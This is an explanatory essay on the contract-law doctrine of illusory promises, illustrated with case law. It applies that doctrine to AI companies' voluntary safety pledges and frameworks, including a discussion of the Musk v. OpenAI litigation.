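# Illusory promises and the voluntary safety commitments of AI companies

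## What an illusory promise is, and why the question arises for AI safety pledges

An illusory promise is a statement worded as a promise that leaves the speaker entirely free not to perform. Courts in common-law countries, where judges develop much of the law through their decisions, do not treat such a statement as a promise. The rule usually comes up in ordinary commercial disputes, such as those over employment handbooks, supply agreements and leases. The companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have published many safety commitments, some jointly with governments, and the rule also helps readers work out which of those commitments oblige a company to do anything.

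### One sale and one changed clause

Suppose a seller offers a buyer her car for $500, and the buyer agrees to pay. Each has made a promise. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the leading American summary of contract law, defines a promise as a "manifestation of intention to act or refrain from acting in a specified way", made so that the other person can fairly take it as a commitment. The person who makes a promise is the promisor, and the person who receives it is the promisee. The seller is therefore the promisor of the car, and the buyer is the promisor of the money. H2O's *Introduction*, part of a free online law casebook, reproduces the Restatement's definition of a contract as a promise or set of promises for whose breach the law gives a remedy.

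American courts generally take an objective approach, judging a person's words and conduct by the impression they would give a reasonable person. *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017) includes the example of a man who signs an agreement to buy a condominium, honestly believing that he is only reserving it. Under the objective approach, he has bought it.

The two promises in the car sale are binding because each is given in exchange for the other. Lawyers call what is given in exchange "consideration". Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts* introduces the topic with section 71 of the Restatement, under which the promisor must seek something in exchange for the promise and the promisee must give it in exchange for that promise. Consideration need not be money. In *Hamer v. Sidway* (1891), New York's highest court enforced an uncle's promise to pay his nephew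 $5,000 for giving up drink, tobacco, swearing and gambling at cards or billiards until he turned 21. The nephew had a legal right to do most of those things and gave it up at his uncle's request.

Suppose now that the seller says, "Give me $500 and I will sell you my car if I wish." The buyer learns nothing about what the seller will do, because the seller keeps her word whether or not she sells the car. H2O's *Illusory Promises* contrasts a nearly identical offer with an offer to sell the car if it rains tomorrow. The second offer is valid because the seller does not control the weather and has to sell if it rains. An offer to sell if she mows her lawn tomorrow is probably illusory, since she can avoid the sale by not mowing.

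Under the Restatement's official comments, words that "make performance entirely optional with the 'promisor' whatever may happen", and whatever else the promisor does, "do not constitute a promise" (section 2, comment e). An illusory assurance therefore "is not consideration for a return promise" (section 77, comment a).

No court has to adopt these two comments on illusory promises, which are part of a Restatement, not legislation. The American Law Institute (2025), a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes its Restatements mainly for courts and aims to state the common law clearly, as it stands or as a court might appropriately state it. Balganesh (2022) notes in *Relying on Restatements* that law students still learn early to regard them as "highly persuasive", and judges quote the two comments when they decide cases.

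The word "entirely" matters because a promise can leave the promisor wide discretion and still be real. Samuel Williston, who wrote one of the standard American treatises on contracts, showed the limit with two examples. A promise to give whichever of a thousand listed objects the promisor prefers is binding, and if he gives nothing, the promisee can recover the value of the cheapest. A promise to give anything the promisor chooses is illusory because, as Williston writes in *Offers And Agreements Where The Promisor Retains An Option*, the promisor could satisfy it with "something so infinitely near nothing" that it has no calculable value. A promise fails for this reason only when nothing the promisor could do or omit would break it.

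### When one side has promised nothing

In the altered car sale, the buyer is not bound either. He promised $500 in return for words that committed the seller to nothing, so his promise lacks consideration, and neither party can sue the other.

In one Maryland case, for example, Ronnie Cheek took a job as a senior sales executive at United Healthcare. On his first day, in January 2001, he signed a form agreeing to take any legal dispute about his employment to arbitration, where a private tribunal decides the case instead of a court. The company's policy required arbitration for such disputes but let the company change or revoke the policy at any time, without notice, at its "sole and absolute discretion". Within seven months United told Cheek it was eliminating his position. He sued, and the company asked the court to send him to arbitration.

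Maryland's highest court refused to enforce the arbitration agreement in *Cheek v. United Healthcare of the Mid-Atlantic, Inc.* Judge Battaglia reasoned that United could revoke its arbitration policy even after an arbitrator had ruled against the company, so its promise to arbitrate was "no real promise at all" and could not support Cheek's promise in return. The court thought it made no difference that United had never used this power. A company's good behaviour so far is evidence of what it is likely to do, but does not oblige it to continue.

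The rule has a limit, because a promisor with complete freedom under one clause may still have given other consideration for the return promise. United argued that it had given Cheek a job, but the Maryland court would not look outside the arbitration agreement for consideration. Not all courts are this strict. In a 2011 decision that appears in H2O's *Enforceability*, the Colorado Supreme Court held that an employer who refrains from dismissing a worker it could lawfully dismiss has given consideration for the worker's promise not to compete.

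In Maryland, Cheek, the promisee, successfully used the doctrine as a defence to escape a promise of his own. A member of the public who wants to hold an AI company to a safety pledge has usually promised the company nothing, so she has nothing to escape. She wants the company to keep its pledge, and if the pledge is illusory, contract law gives her no claim to that. Even if the pledge is a real promise, she still has to explain what the company received for making it.

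### Four defects that are easy to confuse

People often call a promise illusory when they mean only that no court would enforce it. At least four defects can make a promise unenforceable.

| Defect | How it would sound in the car sale | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Illusory | "I will sell you my car for $500 if I wish." | Any limit on the seller's freedom |
| Gratuitous | "I will give you my car." | Anything asked for in return |
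| Too vague | "For $500 I will help you with transport." | A way to tell whether the seller has broken her word |
| Not meant to be legally binding | "I will sell you my car for $500, but on my honour only and not as a legal agreement." | Willingness to answer for it in court |

A gratuitous promise is a real commitment, often made in plain terms, but the speaker asks for nothing in exchange, and courts do not enforce most such promises. Cases are harder when the promisee has acted on the promise. In *Kirksey v. Kirksey* (1845), a man in Alabama wrote to his brother's widow that if she came to see him, he would let her have a place to raise her family. She gave up her home, moved more than sixty miles with her children, and lived on his land for two years before he moved her to an uncomfortable house in the woods and later made her leave that too. The Alabama Supreme Court held that his promise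 was gratuitous and reversed the $200 verdict she had won, though the judge who wrote the opinion noted that he himself would have counted her move as consideration.

In 1940, the Iowa Supreme Court ruled against a cinema that had refused to pay a $275 prize to a couple who had only signed a register and waited on the pavement outside. It held that the promise was enforceable because signing up and coming forward in time were what the cinema had asked for. The widow gave up far more by moving than the couple did by spending an evening at the cinema, yet she lost. On the usual reading of the two cases, the cinema wanted the couple's acts in exchange for its promise, while the brother-in-law's letter described only what the widow had to do to receive a gift.

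A formal document does not supply missing consideration either. In *In re Greene* (1930), another decision that Verkerke collects, a man had promised a former lover $1,000 a month, a life insurance policy and four years' rent. The promise was in a sealed document that recited a payment of $1 "and other good and valuable consideration". The federal judge rejected her claim for $375,700. "The parties may shout consideration to the housetops," he wrote, but without an actual exchange there is no contract to enforce.

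A vague promise has a different defect from an illusory one. Section 33 of the Restatement requires the terms of an agreement to be certain enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken it and to choose a suitable remedy. "I will sell if I wish" is easily clear enough to meet that requirement, while "I will help you with transport" is too vague, although the speaker has plainly undertaken to do something.

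Even lawyers treat vague promises and optional ones as the same thing. *Illusory Promise Definition*, from the legal publisher Nolo, puts both under one heading, and the opinion in *Cheek* quotes with approval a federal appeals court that did likewise. This is somewhat understandable, because a promisor can satisfy a vague enough term by doing very little, which leaves him almost as free as an express option would. Williston himself listed a promise to leave someone "a share" of a fortune among the illusory ones. Yet he also observed that an illusory promise may be indefinite, lack consideration, or both, and that a perfectly clear promise can still fail for lack of consideration.

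The distinction matters for people who act on what they have heard. Under promissory estoppel, courts can sometimes enforce a promise made without consideration if the promisee foreseeably relied on it and injustice would otherwise follow. Metzger and Phillips, writing in the *Southwestern Law Journal*, found that some courts had used this rule to protect reliance on indefinite promises. Such cases were rare and controversial, though the Restatement approves of them. Someone who relied on an illusory promise has a weaker argument, because promissory estoppel requires a promise and, under comment e, an illusory promise is not one.

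The last defect depends on what the parties communicate about the law itself. Most people never think about courts when they make everyday bargains, but those bargains still bind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* quotes section 21 of the Restatement, under which nobody has to intend legal consequences to make a contract, but a stated intention that a promise should have none may prevent a contract from forming. A seller who adds "on my honour only" may sincerely intend to sell the car, but she has told the buyer not to expect a court's help if she changes her mind.

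### Two families of AI commitment and three checks

AI companies have made their safety commitments in two main forms. One is the pledge that several companies sign with a government. An early American example is the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which the signatories said they intended to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The newest such pledge is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of 29 September 2026, which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes as a voluntary document and a path toward self-regulation. The other form is the safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which a single developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. In both forms, companies take on tasks that a legislature could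 have assigned to them by statute. The exact wording matters because, where no statute covers the same ground, the text is the main thing an outsider can hold a company to.

Three checks show how far such a text binds the company. The first is whether there is a contract. That means looking for an identifiable promisee, something the company asked for in return, terms definite enough for a court to apply, and no statement that the document lacks legal force. A commitment labelled "voluntary" can still be a contract, because every contract is voluntary in the sense that the parties chose to enter it, and the word may mean only that no law required the company to sign.

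The second check is how much discretion the company keeps. For each sentence that begins with an undertaking, a reader can ask what the company would have to do, or fail to do, to break it. If nothing would break it, the sentence is illusory in the Restatement's sense. The question matters even for a pledge that is plainly not a contract, because a regulator or customer who accuses the company of misleading the public also has to show what the company led people to expect.

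The third check is who can change the text, and on what notice. This requires reading the whole document, because the power to amend may appear far from the promise it affects. United's policy described arbitration as "final, exclusive and required", but a different sentence in the same summary allowed the company to revoke it.

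## First check: is a public safety pledge a contract at all?

Most published safety pledges are not contracts, because nobody gave the company anything in return. A contract claim based on such a pledge would therefore fail whether or not the pledge is also illusory.

Suppose an AI developer writes on its website, "Before we release any new model, we will have outside experts test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon." The developer later releases a model without the test, and a woman who had read the pledge sues for breach of contract. The pledge is not illusory, since the developer broke it by skipping the test, but she would probably still lose.

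She first has to find an offer, a proposal she could turn into a contract by accepting it. An offer states or implies what accepting would involve. The developer's pledge describes only what the developer will do, so a reader who approves of it still has nothing to accept.

She also has to show a bargain. An English case in H2O's casebook illustrates that even a promise to keep an offer open needs one. In June 1874 John Dodds signed an offer to sell George Dickinson some property for £800 and promised to keep it open until 9 a.m. on Friday. On Thursday he sold to someone else, and Dickinson heard of it before he tried to accept. The court held that Dodds had been free to sell because Dickinson had given nothing for the promise to wait.

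A developer gains something from a safety pledge, such as a better reputation, more customers and perhaps more patience from legislators. Under the Restatement's bargain rule, these gains count only if the developer sought them in exchange for its promise. Eisenberg (1982), in *The Principles of Consideration*, thinks the rule is too narrow. He would have courts consider the harm a broken promise does, the difficulty of proving the promise, and whether people normally make that kind of promise with deliberation. A safety pledge is easy to prove because anyone can save a copy, and a company drafts it with some care. But a single reader rarely loses anything measurable when a company skips a test, so the woman's claim looks weak even under Eisenberg's broader approach.

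Her remaining problems are who the promisee is and whether the company meant to be legally bound. A contractual duty is owed to a particular promisee, and a pledge made for the good of "society" or "humanity" does not identify one. A disclaimer of legal force would usually defeat her claim in an American court. English courts go further and require an intention to create legal relations, although they presume one in business dealings.

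### An offer to all the world

A company can still make a contract with a stranger who has only read its advertisement. The best-known example is *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1892. The company sold an inhaled remedy and advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using it three times daily for two weeks. Mrs Carlill used it as directed, caught influenza and claimed the money.

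The company raised nearly every objection that an AI developer might raise today. It argued that the advertisement was a "mere puff", but the advertisement said that the company had deposited £1,000 at a bank to show its sincerity. It argued that nobody can contract with the whole world. Lord Justice Bowen replied that the company had made an offer to the world and a contract only with those who came forward and met its conditions. Mrs Carlill also did not have to announce her acceptance beforehand. Bowen pointed out that when someone advertises a reward for a lost dog, nobody expects the police to write and accept before they start looking.

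The company also objected that the advertisement was too vague and that Mrs Carlill had given no consideration. The advertisement did not say how long the protection lasted, and the judges preferred different readings, but she won on each of them because she fell ill while still using the ball. Lord Justice Lindley found consideration both in the sales that public use of the remedy would produce and in the inconvenience to Mrs Carlill of using it three times a day at the company's request.

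Lawyers call this a unilateral contract, because one side promises and the other accepts by acting, without promising anything. The American scholar Karl Llewellyn thought such contracts so rare that they belonged in the "freak tent". Pettit (*Modern Unilateral Contracts*, 2019, a reprint of a much older article) found American courts using them widely to hold employers, governments and schools to what they had told individuals. Pettit argued that since these courts no longer needed to find a promise on the other side, the crucial question became whether the institution had made any promise.

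The pledge to test for biological-weapons risk clearly contains a promise, but it lacks a request like the one in the smoke ball advertisement, which told readers what to do, how often and for how long. A developer could add a request by offering $50,000 to the first person who shows that it released a model without outside testing. That person would have a good contract claim to the money. They could not make the developer carry out the test, just as Mrs Carlill could claim £100 but could not require the smoke ball company to keep her healthy.

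### Employees and the staff handbook

Employees are better placed than the public because they give their employer their labor. American courts have sometimes treated a staff handbook as an offer that employees accept by continuing to work. Several decisions, including *Toussaint v. Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Michigan* (1980), have held that statements in a manual can become part of the employment contract. In *Jones v. East Center for Community Mental Health* (1984), an Ohio court asked why an employer would adopt such policies if it did not expect to benefit from them. It thought that letting employers attract loyal staff with promises of fair treatment and then disown those promises would often cause injustice.

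A safety researcher at the developer could try the same argument after the skipped test. She would have to explain why a public website statement about how the company treats its models was a term of her employment. She would also have to show a loss of her own, but the company kept paying her salary. The handbook cases fit much better where the promise concerns the staff themselves. If the company promised in its manual not to punish anyone for reporting a skipped test, then dismissed her for reporting one, she could point to a promise about her employment and the loss of her job.

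Even then, her claim might fail because of a sentence elsewhere in the manual. The Ohio court stressed that the employer had neither reserved a right to dismiss at will nor told employees that the manual had no legal significance. Employers can easily add both statements. Many handbooks also allow for later changes, which the third check covers.

### Customers and the airline privacy cases

Paying customers have given consideration too, but they must show that the pledge was part of what they bought. The closest decisions concern airlines that published privacy policies and then handed over passenger records after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

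Northwest Airlines gave NASA the names, addresses, credit card numbers and itineraries of people who had flown with it between July and December 2001, for research on airline security. Passengers sued in several states. In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations* (2004), a federal judge in North Dakota dismissed their contract claim because broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts, the passengers had not alleged that they ever read the airline's privacy policy, and they had not identified any loss that contract law compensates.

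All three reasons would be problems for a customer who sued over a safety framework. But *Dyer* is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the judge heard only the airline's side. The passengers had not answered its arguments on the contract claim and had asked to drop the claim. Passengers in Minnesota did argue that Northwest's policy was a unilateral contract, according to Quimbee's *In re Northwest Airlines Privacy Litigation*, but they also lost. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Passenger Privacy Rights and Airlines*, reports that the courts in the Northwest cases found no proof that the policy was part of the passenger's contract with the airline.

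In 2005, a New York federal court also dismissed a contract claim based on a privacy policy, but it assumed that the policy was a contract. JetBlue had given more than five million passenger records to a defence contractor, although its policy said that it would not share personal information with third parties. According to Goldman's *When Does a Privacy Policy Breach Support a Breach of Contract Claim?*, the claim failed because the passengers had lost no money. Goldman finds this unsettling, since privacy breaches rarely cause economic loss and customers might then have no effective remedy against a company that ignores its own policy. He also regrets that the court did not consider whether a published policy can bind the company without binding its customers.

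Breaches of safety pledges have the same problem with damages. If a developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, a subscriber has received the service she paid for. If something goes badly wrong, the people harmed may never have been customers.

A company can also avoid forming a contract by stating that its policy is not one. When Teresa McGarry sued Delta Air Lines over a data breach in 2017, Delta pointed out that its privacy policy expressly said it was not a contract. FBT Gibbons, a law firm, describes the ruling for Delta as the first to reject a privacy obligation to customers because of such a disclaimer. Manatt's *Court Holds Delta's Privacy Policy Isn't a Contract* reports that the judge also held that a federal statute on airline deregulation overrode McGarry's claims. An AI company could include the same kind of disclaimer in its safety pledge, though it could not rely on the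 airline statute.

Customers with bargaining power can avoid most of these difficulties by making the safety framework an express term of the sales contract. If a hospital or bank buys access to a model on those terms, the sale has an offer, a price and an identified promisee, so it no longer matters whether the public framework would have been a contract by itself.

### Promises made to somebody else

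A person can sometimes enforce a contract that other people made for her benefit. In *Lawrence v. Fox* (1859), New York's highest court let a creditor sue a man who had promised the debtor that he would pay the debt. The Restatement limits this right to "intended" beneficiaries, the people the parties meant to benefit. Anyone else who would have gained from the promise being kept is an "incidental" beneficiary and cannot sue.

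This seems promising for safety pledges, which companies say they make for the public's benefit, but it requires a contract between the company and someone else. If a developer's agreement with a government is only a political declaration, no outsider can acquire contractual rights under it.

Even a binding contract with a government would not necessarily let members of the public sue. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had contracted with a city to supply its fire hydrants. The company failed to provide enough water during a fire, and a warehouse burned down. The New York court refused to let the warehouse's owner sue on the city's contract, fearing that the company would otherwise face crushing liability to everyone in the city. The Restatement has a similar rule for people who contract with a government to serve the public: they are not usually liable to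 individual citizens for the resulting losses unless the contract says so. An AI safety contract could benefit far more people than a city's hydrants do, which gives a court more reason for caution.

### Reliance in place of a bargain

A pledge that lacks consideration may still be enforceable under promissory estoppel, which protects foreseeable reliance on a promise. Section 90 of the Restatement covers reliance by the promisee or a third person, whether they act or refrain from acting. A court can enforce the promise only if injustice can't be avoided otherwise, and it can limit the remedy as justice requires.

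The limit on the remedy can be significant. In *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965), a Wisconsin baker sold his bakery, bought and resold a small grocery, and moved his family because a supermarket chain had assured him he would get a franchise. The chain kept raising its demands, and the deal collapsed. The court awarded him what he had lost by relying on the assurances, but not the profits he had hoped to make from the franchise. Someone who successfully sued an AI company might similarly recover her expenses but not get an order requiring the company to carry out the test it promised.

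An employee probably has the best chance of proving reliance. Suppose a researcher turned down a better-paid post because the developer's recruiter showed her the company's testing pledge and said the company would keep it. She can identify the promise, the decision it influenced and the salary she gave up. A business customer might have comparable evidence if it built a product around a model and had to withdraw the product after learning that the developer had skipped a promised test. An ordinary subscriber may lose no more than a month's fee.

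Investors can prove how much money they put in, but they must also show that the pledge persuaded them to invest and that its breach lost them money. A breach such as skipping a test may instead raise the value of their shares by bringing a product to market sooner.

A government might argue that it held off on regulation because companies had promised to regulate themselves. Section 90 covers people who refrain from acting, and the companies would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen this response. The government would still have to prove that it would otherwise have legislated, which is difficult because legislators vote for different reasons. It can also pass the postponed law at any time, so a court may doubt that enforcing the pledge is the only way to avoid injustice.

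All of these claimants need a promise, and lawyers disagree about whether an illusory one is enough. Metzger and Phillips (1990), in *Promissory Estoppel and Reliance on Illusory Promises*, argue that it sometimes should be, although few courts have said so openly. Their main example is *Grouse v. Group Health Plan* (1981). A pharmacist quit his job and turned down another offer because a clinic had promised to hire him, but the clinic then hired someone else. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the clinic's promise was illusory, because either side could have ended the employment at any time. It still let him recover what he lost by giving up the job and the other offer, reasoning that he could assume he would get a good-faith chance to do the work.

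Other courts have refused to enforce such assurances. In *Spooner v. Reserve Life Insurance Co.* (1955), an insurer announced a bonus plan to attract ambitious agents, but its bulletin called the bonus a "voluntary contribution" that it could reduce or withhold with or without notice. The Washington Supreme Court thought the company had come "perilously near the perpetration of a fraud", yet held that the agents had no real promise to enforce. A Wisconsin farmer also lost his case in 1967. He had sold his livestock at a loss because Sears promised him permanent employment, and Sears dismissed him within a year. The court held that "permanent employment" legally meant a job that either side could end at will, and that Sears had therefore kept its promise by hiring him.

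Critics of Metzger and Phillips's position say that nobody can reasonably rely on a promise the law will not enforce. Metzger and Phillips reply that this is circular, because courts would refuse to enforce illusory promises on the ground that reliance on them is unreasonable, and the reliance would be unreasonable because courts refuse to enforce them. The critics' argument would also have prevented promissory estoppel from developing. It assumes that people know the law and plan around it, and the Wisconsin farmer evidently did not.

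The reply works well for people like the farmer and the pharmacist, who had no reason to suspect that a plain offer of work committed the employer to so little. It is less persuasive where the promisor openly reserves its freedom, as the insurer did in its bulletin. A company does much the same when it publishes a safety framework and states in it that it may depart from the framework. Metzger and Phillips accept that experienced parties will find it harder to defend their reliance on clear terms. Many of those with the most to lose from a broken safety pledge, such as investors, governments and large customers, employ lawyers to read such documents.

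### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the closest an AI case has come to testing these ideas. Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and gave it about $38 million over the following years. He later accused the others of abandoning what he called the "Founding Agreement", which he said required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly.

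Musk had far more evidence of a promise than someone who has only read a pledge on a company's website. *Musk v. Altman* (2026), an order by US District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dated 15 January 2026, sets out emails in which the founders discussed open-source technology, public benefit and safety as "a first-class requirement". In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay" with the nonprofit, which comes close to asking for a promise in exchange for money. Altman answered the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, but this falls short of a commitment. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and transferred all its employees there, along with substantially all the intellectual property that the nonprofit had developed.

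No court decided whether the founders had made a contract. Musk's federal lawsuit, filed in August 2024, included a claim for breach of an implied contract, one that a court infers from the parties' conduct. In October 2025, after the judge ordered him to choose between theories, he dropped that claim and pursued unjust enrichment, which requires a defendant to return a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. Without the contract claim, his claim that Microsoft had interfered with the contract failed. The judge also rejected his separate unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft because he had not shown that it obtained any benefit directly from him.

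Musk's most distinctive claim was breach of charitable trust. Under this doctrine, a gift for a specific charitable purpose can oblige the recipient to use it for that purpose, even though the donor gets nothing in return. In March 2025 the judge had refused to block OpenAI's restructuring because whether a trust existed was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Her 2026 order left the question for trial. OpenAI argued that Musk had given money for its general purposes, while he testified that he had attached two conditions, open source and nonprofit status, neither of which was safety. She also confirmed that a donor may sue to enforce such a trust, a right the general public does not have.

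The judge also allowed a fraud claim to proceed. Under California law, someone who makes a promise implies that he intends to keep it, so a promise made without that intention can be a false statement of fact. The evidence included notes that Brockman wrote in November 2017, after he and Altman had reassured Musk. In them he wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and added that saying so would turn out to be a lie if they formed a for-profit company three months later. A jury never considered this claim. Reuters reported on 24 April 2026 that the judge had dismissed the fraud claims at the suggestion of Musk, who wanted to simplify the trial.

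That left the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had assisted the alleged breach of trust. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the verdict was advisory, and the jurors did not decide the claim against Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge agreed with the jury and dismissed both main claims as untimely. OpenAI had argued at trial that the donations came without conditions, but The Decoder (2026) reported that the jury answered questions only about the time limits.

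The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult to win. She had also reserved other claims, mostly under competition law, for a second phase. Those claims do not depend on a founding agreement.

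The case is therefore weak evidence of whether a court would enforce an AI company's founding promises, but it ended on the time limit for suing, which could also defeat a claim based on a safety pledge. Musk made his last payment in September 2020 and argued that OpenAI changed so gradually that he could not have discovered the full extent of the change until 2023. Companies can weaken safety commitments just as gradually, and if a promisee waits for an unmistakable breach, the time limit may already have started running from an earlier, smaller one.

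## Second check: how much freedom not to perform do the words leave?

A company can enter a valid contract and still promise very little about safety, because it may keep the right to decide later whether to act. To measure that freedom, a reader can ask of each sentence what the company must do, which choices it has kept, and whether any of those choices lets it do nothing without giving anything up. A promise is illusory only if it leaves the company such a choice.

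Cost matters because a promisor may have to pay to use a way out. Suppose the seller of the car says, "Give me $100 now, and next week I will either sell you the car for another $400 or return your $100 plus $20." Refusing to sell would cost her $20, so her promise is real, though it is worth much less to the buyer than a firm promise to sell.

### Freedom to do nothing

A New York creditor lost a case in 1895 because his promise to hold off collecting a debt left him free to collect it at any time. The debt was already overdue when he accepted a note for it, payable on demand, which the debtor's wife signed as security. In return, he told the couple, "I will hold it until such time as I want my money." He waited about two years and then sued the wife.

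In *Strong v. Sheffield*, Chief Judge Andrews of the New York Court of Appeals found no consideration for a wife's signature on her husband's note. The creditor had promised only to hold the note until he wanted his money, so he could have sued the day he received it without breaking his word. He waited two years, but the wait did not count as consideration, because a court tests consideration "by the agreement, and not by what was done under it".

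The creditor weakened his own position by adding that he would wait only as long as he liked. Andrews explained that if the debtor had simply asked for more time, and the creditor had then waited a reasonable period, the waiting itself would have been consideration. An agreement to wait that names no period also counts as an agreement to wait a reasonable time. By adding those words, the creditor removed a limit that the court would otherwise have supplied. A company does the same when it adds "at our discretion" to a safety commitment that would be firmer without the phrase.

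Governments make such promises too. Under an agreement approved in 1952, the Australian government and a mining company set up a timber company in New Guinea. If Australia charged customs duty on the timber company's products, the government would pay it a subsidy at a rate "determined by the Commonwealth from time to time", up to the amount of the duty. The agreement set a maximum subsidy but no minimum. The government paid the timber company's claims for the years up to June 1959 and then stopped. By July 1968 the company's books recorded $1,121,116 as owing.

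In *Placer Development Ltd v The Commonwealth* (1969), a majority of Australia's High Court held that the government owed nothing. Justice Kitto read the subsidy clause as a promise to pay "such subsidy if any" as the government might decide on. Two other judges in the majority added that such promises are not vague, because their meaning is "only too clear".

Placer Development, the mining company's successor, had brought the High Court case. The timber company then lost a tax dispute. It had counted the unpaid subsidies as income each year and had been taxed on them. In *Commonwealth-New Guinea Timbers Ltd v Chief Collector of Taxes* (1972), the Supreme Court of Papua New Guinea held that the company could not deduct the missing subsidies as a bad debt, because the government had never owed that money. The company also could not have its old tax assessments corrected, because it had made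 a mistake about the law. It had relied on several years of full payment, but these were no more binding than the creditor's two years of patience.

### Choosing how to perform

A promisor who must act but can choose the method has made a real promise. The Australian High Court enforced such a contract in *Thorby v Goldberg*, where company directors had to carry out a reorganisation for defined purposes but could decide how. Another Australian court treated a promised salary of between $7,000 and $9,000 as a binding promise of at least $7,000. Similarly, an AI company that promises an outside test but keeps the right to choose the laboratory still has to arrange a test.

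Courts have more difficulty when the promisor has not yet created what it promised. An Australian biotechnology company gave a new employee, Dr Pace, the option to join its "senior staff equity sharing scheme". The company had no such scheme and never set one up. Australian Contract Law's *Biotechnology Australia Pty Ltd v Pace* reports that two of the three judges refused to enforce the promise because the company alone would decide whether a scheme existed and what it offered. Justice Hope dissented and would have required the company to make an honest offer of real value, with expert evidence on the smallest offer that would be reasonable. An AI company that promises to apply its "safety testing programme" before it has one could face the same dispute.

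A promisor can also remain free not to perform even when the words of its promise appear to limit that freedom. In 2014 Brett Evans bought a car for $17,295 and paid another $1,895 for a warranty. More than 26,000 people bought similar warranties, for about $32 million in total. The warranty company stated that it was "not obliged to pay all claims" that met the terms, but that it would always consider the merits of a claim, so as to use its discretion "in a fair or just way". When Evans and the other buyers sued for their money back, the company argued that these words restricted its discretion and made the promise real.

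Justice Beach rejected this argument in the Federal Court of Australia's *Evans v Davantage Group Pty Ltd* (2019). As he read the clause, the company had promised only to consider each claim, and it could accept that a claim was good and still refuse to pay. He asked the company's barrister for an example of a claim that met every other term but could be fairly or justly rejected, and the barrister could not give one. Beach held that the promise of cover was illusory, and that a discretion can make a promise illusory even when the contract limits that discretion, if the limits are "vacuously worded" or apply only to procedure.

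Many safety documents contain similar language. A company that undertakes to "consider", "review" or "assess" a risk has promised a procedure, which it can complete before releasing the model anyway. Adverbs such as "responsibly" may add nothing. Beach accepted that courts can apply broad standards like reasonableness when a contract gives them a goal to measure conduct against, but he found no such goal behind "fair or just". He also noted that the warranty company did not have to give reasons for refusing a claim, so a customer could hardly prove that a refusal was unfair. An outsider who doubts a company's private judgment about a model would face the same difficulty.

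*Evans* is a ruling by one trial judge on a preliminary question in a consumer case, and American courts might have treated the clause more generously.

### Conditions

A condition is an event that must happen before a promised performance falls due. Suppose a developer promises to give a government laboratory early access to a model if the laboratory asks for it. The developer may never have to do anything, but its promise is real because it does not control whether the laboratory asks. A promise of access "if we decide to take part in the laboratory's programme" is illusory because the developer itself decides whether the condition is met.

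Often the promisor can influence the event without fully controlling it, and courts then usually expect an honest attempt to bring it about. LexPlug's *Fry v. George Elkins Co* describes a home buyer whose purchase depended on his getting a loan. A mortgage company sent him application forms, but he never applied to it, and he told the broker's representative that he had lost all interest in the house. He then tried to cancel, giving his lack of a loan as the reason. The trial court found that he had broken the contract by not making a good-faith effort to get a loan, and the sellers kept most of his $4,250 deposit.

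In other contracts the promisor is the only judge of whether the condition has been met. Peter Mattei, a property developer, was planning a shopping centre beside land owned by Amelia Hopper. He agreed to buy her land for $57,500, paid a $1,000 deposit and had 120 days to complete the purchase. The deal was subject to his agents obtaining shopping centre leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". Hopper withdrew before the 120 days were up. The trial court thought she could, because Mattei had been free to call any lease unsatisfactory and so had promised nothing.

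In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), the Supreme Court of California reversed that ruling. The judges divided satisfaction clauses into two groups. If the clause concerns commercial quality or whether a machine works, the promisor can reject only what a reasonable person would reject. If it concerns taste or judgment, the promisor can rely on his own opinion, as long as it is honest. The judges put Mattei's clause about leases in the second group because a landlord has to weigh many things, including the rent, the length of the lease and the tenant's finances. His duty to judge honestly was enough to make his promise real, because it barred him from pretending to dislike a lease when he had simply changed his mind about the land.

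Australia's High Court reasoned similarly in *Meehan v Jones* (1982), where a man had agreed to buy land with an oil refinery on it if he could find satisfactory finance. Justice Mason held that the buyer had to act honestly, or perhaps honestly and reasonably, when looking for finance and deciding whether to accept it.

Safety clauses could fall into either of the California court's groups. If a company promises extra safeguards for any model that passes a stated score on a named test, a court can check the score. If it promises them for any model it considers dangerous, a court would probably ask only whether the company's opinion was honest.

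### When courts add a good-faith limit

Mattei's contract did not mention honesty, but the court relied on a duty of good faith that American courts imply in every contract. In *Bleecher v. Conte*, the Supreme Court of California described this as a duty not to deprive the other side of the benefits it was due under the contract. When a contract gives one party discretion, the duty requires that party to use it honestly and for its intended purpose.

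Courts sometimes go further and imply a promise to make an effort. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon, was a fashion designer whose endorsement helped sell clothes. She gave Otis Wood the exclusive right for at least a year to place her endorsements and market her designs, in return for half the profits. She then endorsed products without telling him and kept the money. When Wood sued, she argued that he had never promised to do any work, so she was not bound either.

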